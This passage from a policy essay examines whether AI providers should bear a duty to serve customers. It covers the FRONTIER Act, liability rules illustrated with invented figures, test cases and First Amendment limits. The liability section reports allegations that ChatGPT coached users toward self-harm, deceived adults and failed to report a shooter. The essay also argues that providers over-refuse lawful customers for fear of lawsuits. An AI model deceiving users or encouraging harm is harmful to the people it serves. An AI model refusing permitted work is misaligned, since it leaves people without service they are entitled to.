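The Commerce Department's June restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order of that length would have ended before Anthropic could ask a judge whether the evidence justified it. Even so, Anthropic would have been better off than it was in June, because the order would have had to describe the danger and state what would end the restrictions. Commerce would also have had trouble showing a risk of more than 50 casualties if small models could do the same thing. The bill makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still restrict it under export law for a different stated reason, such as foreign military intelligence.

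Customers would not get a hearing, even if an order named them. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a hospital might lose access for weeks without learning why. A better bill would let affected customers submit evidence and require the developer to tell them that an order existed, unless this would alert a suspect. Fathom criticizes the bill for letting the government step in only when catastrophe was close. Earlier and milder orders would probably help customers too, since a developer with a month to fix a filter is less likely to shut everyone out overnight.

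The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), shows only that the House referred it to two committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. If this Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

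The rewrite matters to any state that wants to impose a duty to serve. The July text stops states from imposing new duties on AI developers in safety transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under it, a state could order developers to serve the public, but probably could not require outside audits of refusals that developers justify by catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. A court might doubt that a law making a company serve more people is "more protective", and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

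### Who pays when a customer does harm

A provider that must serve strangers will ask for immunity from liability for what they do. Railways that had to carry chlorine tried to shift liability onto shippers for the same reason. A provider liable for everything its customers do will refuse too many of them.

AI companies face more legal pressure to refuse than to serve. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state is suing for public nuisance and under its Unfair Competition Law, and that OpenAI objected to being singled out over a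 problem every major laboratory has identified.

OpenAI could not have prevented this lawsuit by refusing customers, because the models were under internal testing. Other cases concern what ChatGPT told its users. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states accuse the chatbot of harming children and deceiving adults, for instance by coaching people to hurt themselves or others. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it challenges. People whom OpenAI wrongly turns away have no comparable legal recourse, so its lawyers have good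 reason to recommend caution.

A calculation with invented figures shows how liability and a duty to serve work together. Suppose a provider earns $4,000 from each security firm that applies for attack code, and the service is worth another $20,000 to the average applicant. One applicant in 100 is a gang that would do $3 million of harm. A $2,000 check catches nine gangs out of ten. The expected harm per applicant is then:

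Without the check: $3,000,000 ÷ 100 = $30,000

With the check: $3,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $3,000

| Rule | What the provider does | Provider's gain per applicant | Gain to everyone per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to serve; liable for all harm | Refuses everyone | $0 | $0 |
| Duty to serve; full immunity | Serves without checking | $4,000 | −$6,000 |
| Duty to serve; liable for all harm | Checks and serves at a loss | −$1,000 | $19,000 |
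| Duty to serve; liable only if it skips the check | Checks and serves | $2,000 | $19,000 |

A duty to serve with full immunity is the worst combination in this example, even worse than refusing everybody. Full liability does better than it first appears, because the provider could raise its price by $1,000 and applicants would still gain a lot. But it works only if the provider can estimate the risk and pay for the harm. No company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and a provider afraid of bankruptcy might charge so much that it would in effect be refusing applicants.

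Liability for skipping the check therefore gives the best incentives. Under that rule, the provider would serve ordinary applicants even without a duty, since each one brings in $2,000. The duty matters when the provider has another reason to refuse. If an applicant's rival scanner would cost the provider $5,000 in sales, the provider gains $3,000 by refusing, so the penalty for a wrongful refusal has to exceed $3,000 to deter this.

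This arrangement has two gaps. First, a provider that has completed the required check has no reason to act on later warning signs, so it should lose its protection if it has specific evidence of danger and does nothing. The allegation in British Columbia is of this kind. Second, the gangs that pass the check still do $3,000 of harm per applicant, and their victims may have nobody to sue.

Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine business. It limited the companies' liability and set up a fund for injured people, financed by a small tax on each dose. In the example, a levy of $3,000 on each licensed customer would cover the expected harm and still leave the service well worth buying. An attack on a power grid could exhaust such a fund, so the government would have to cover any shortfall.

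Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, but this finding concerns the bank that has to repair its software, not the AI provider. It is still a reason not to make the provider liable for every loss, because a hospital that knew it would recover all its losses would have less reason to install patches.

The FRONTIER Act gives immunity to assessors but not to developers. Victims could sue an assessor only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the assessor. This immunity might attract assessors to a risky business, but the threat of losing their licence would be almost the only check on careless ones.

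Record-keeping creates another liability problem. According to the Associated Press, California alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations. If a provider has to keep evidence of its mistakes, future plaintiffs will seek that evidence. American law bars federal air-crash investigators' conclusions from being used in damages lawsuits, and legislators could protect the auditor's sample in the same way. The protection should not cover the provider's original records, or providers could use the audit to hide evidence.

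### Five test cases

| Customer | Result under the model rule | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous security researcher | Gets ordinary help, such as an explanation of a known flaw; gets attack code only with a licence | Someone who cannot safely identify himself to any public body gets no licence |
| Rival AI developer | Gets the same price, speed and capabilities as the provider's own products | The provider can train new models on its model's answers, but the rival cannot |
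| Foreign hospital | Gets ordinary help wherever the provider sells; can license a tester through a recognised foreign regulator | Its country may have no such regulator, or a government order may cut it off |
| Banned user who returns | Stays out if the original evidence still shows a serious danger; otherwise gets a new review | A gang returns under a false name, while an honest user with one passport cannot |
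| Government agency | Gets service on ordinary terms, but cannot demand a use that the provider refuses to everyone | The provider's restrictions may in practice affect only the government |

A licensing body could partly solve the researcher's problem by checking his identity and giving him a numbered licence, so that the provider would know he had passed the check without learning his name. A dissident would still have to trust the licensing body with his identity. That is acceptable under the rule for attack code, but requiring a licence to review ordinary source code would be unreasonable.

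The case of the rival developer reveals a contradiction in the clause on equal restrictions. Under the clause, a provider that forbids distillation should not train its own next model on the current one's answers either, yet developers do this routinely. Applying the clause literally would force every provider to hand its main asset to its competitors, while exempting the provider's own training would let it preserve its lead. An exemption seems necessary, but legislators should describe it as protection for the provider's investment, because calling it a safety measure would be plausible only for dangerous subjects.

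Suppose the hospital is in Kenya and wants to test its own records system. The provider may have nobody who can read the hospital's contract or call its suppliers. Each foreign application would cost more to check, so the provider would be tempted to reject them all. It would be allowed to charge the hospital the real cost of checking, but not to turn it away because of its country.

Sitaraman treats readmitting an excluded customer as a separate question from excluding one. Under the model rule, a ban would expire after two years unless the provider renewed it with reasons, which would give wrongly banned users a second chance. The expiry would do little about organised abusers, who buy new identities instead of waiting.

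The government agency is the hardest case. The model rule lets a provider withhold any use from everyone, so Anthropic could keep its limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. But a provider that opposes guns could forbid everyone from using its model to design firearms, which would in practice exclude only gun makers. Legislators could prevent this by requiring a safety reason for any restriction that falls almost entirely on one lawful trade. But mass surveillance and autonomous warfare are almost entirely government work, so that requirement would also endanger Anthropic's limits.

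One solution is to prevent armies, police forces and intelligence agencies from invoking the duty to serve. They can buy from other suppliers, and the state has legal powers that a private customer such as a gun maker lacks. This exclusion would look odd to a traditional common-carrier lawyer, since railways have always carried soldiers, but it would stop a rule meant to limit private power from increasing government power.

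### Cost, gaming and slow regulators

Outside review could be expensive. If 5 per cent of the people who appealed to Anthropic in the first half of 2026 had asked for outside review, the reviewers would have received about 110 cases a day. A small refundable fee would discourage spammers, and a provider would have to pay for each case it lost. The cost would still raise prices somewhat for everybody, including people no provider would ever refuse.

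Providers would also look for ways around the rule. A company could blame a shortage of computing power, take months over a rival's paperwork, or build a capability into its own product and claim not to sell it separately. Paired applications would detect slow paperwork, and requiring proportional cuts to every customer's allocation would make a shortage less useful as an excuse. Customers would try to evade the rule too, by splitting forbidden work into innocent-looking requests or setting up new companies. The rule lets a provider act on a pattern of requests, but the pattern may still be hard to detect.

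The regulator may be the weakest part of the arrangement, because it would need to revise the list of dangerous capabilities much faster than the Drug Enforcement Administration approved new cannabis growers. The law should therefore set defaults for missed deadlines. Hacking capabilities would come off the list, because leaving them on for years would hurt defenders more, and pathogen design would stay on. If the regulator missed a deadline just before a leap in capabilities like GPT-6 Astra's, the provider would have to rely on the 60-day temporary exception.

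### First Amendment objections

A provider could argue that its model's answers are its own speech, so a duty to serve would force it to speak. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court treated a social network's choice and arrangement of other people's posts as expression. A model's answers might seem even closer to the company's own speech, since the company trained the model. But Justice Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that decisions a company leaves to AI may have a weaker connection to any person's protected expression. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's answers as speech.

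The model rule should be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a law that dictates answers. It would require a provider to open an account but would let its AI model decline to write a racist essay or a political advertisement, as long as it declined for everyone. The closest precedent is probably *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities if their law schools didn't give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court held that the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech.

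A duty to serve modeled on net neutrality could have an awkward loophole. When a federal appeals court declined to reconsider the net neutrality rules for broadband in 2017, two judges explained that the rules applied only to companies that offered customers indiscriminate access to the internet. A company that openly sold a filtered selection of websites would have been exempt. Most AI companies already advertise a model with a particular character and published limits. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a provider could escape the duty by describing its service as curated, as long as customers knew this before they signed up.

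The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make providers publish their criteria and reasons. Courts usually allow rules that make sellers state plain facts about their services, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Making a provider publish its certificate requirements for attack code would be legally safer than making it publish its views on extremism, so the model rule should require disclosure only for the listed dangers.

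Licensing dangerous capabilities is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than the duty to serve, because a law that forbids a provider to answer unlicensed customers restricts what people may ask and read. Courts have treated computer code as speech, but they allow more regulation of what code does when someone runs it, so a licensing rule for working attack code might survive. A licensing rule for explanations of how viruses spread would be much harder to defend, because the danger lies in what the reader learns.
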